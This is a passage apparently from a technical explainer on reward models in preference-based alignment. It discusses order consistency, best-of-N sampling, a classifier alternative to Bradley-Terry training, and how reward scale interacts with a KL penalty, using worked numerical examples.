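A committed policy also provides poor data for retraining. If nearly all its responses to a prompt are alike, the new comparisons have low connectivity and provide little information about the alternatives. Keeping the policy spread out therefore helps correct the reward model, even if users would be content with one good answer.

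### When only the order of the rewards matters

Some uses of a reward model don't depend on the size of the gaps between rewards. Best-of-N sampling with a reward model, for example, keeps only the top-scoring response. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that such uses require only order consistency, meaning that the reward model ranks responses in the same order as the true reward. Any strictly increasing transformation of the reward would then work equally well, and overconfidence would be harmless.

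Sun and colleagues propose an alternative to Bradley-Terry training that relies on this. An ordinary classifier takes one response at a time and predicts whether a labeller preferred it, and the classifier's score becomes the reward. They tested the approach in more than 12,000 training runs with six language models and consider it an effective and more flexible option.

The classifier's scale is different, however. If A beats B three times in four and the two are compared only with each other, the classifier's log-odds are log 3 for A and −log 3 for B, so the gap is 2 log 3, twice the Bradley-Terry gap. Best-of-N sampling gives the same results with either reward, but under a KL penalty, switching from the Bradley-Terry reward to the classifier's has the same effect as halving β.

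The contrast is clearer with a more extreme transformation. Suppose three equally likely responses have rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Cubing the rewards gives 0, 1 and 8, which preserves their order but, at β = 1, raises the probability of the top response from 0.67 to 0.999.

The argument from order also assumes that the policy can choose separately for each prompt. Suppose a policy must use one style for two prompts. A terse style earns rewards of 3 and 0, and a detailed style earns 1 on both, so the terse style has the higher total. Taking square roots leaves the order of all four rewards unchanged, but the totals become 1.7 and 2, so the detailed style now has the higher total. Language models share parameters across prompts, so the relative sizes of the rewards can matter even without a KL penalty.

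Overconfidence in the reward model does not affect best-of-N sampling, which depends only on how the model ranks the responses. If A and B are equally likely and the reward model scores A even slightly higher, the best of 4 samples is A 94 per cent of the time, and the best of 16 is A 99.998 per cent of the time. These figures are the same whether 51 or 99 per cent of labellers prefer A.
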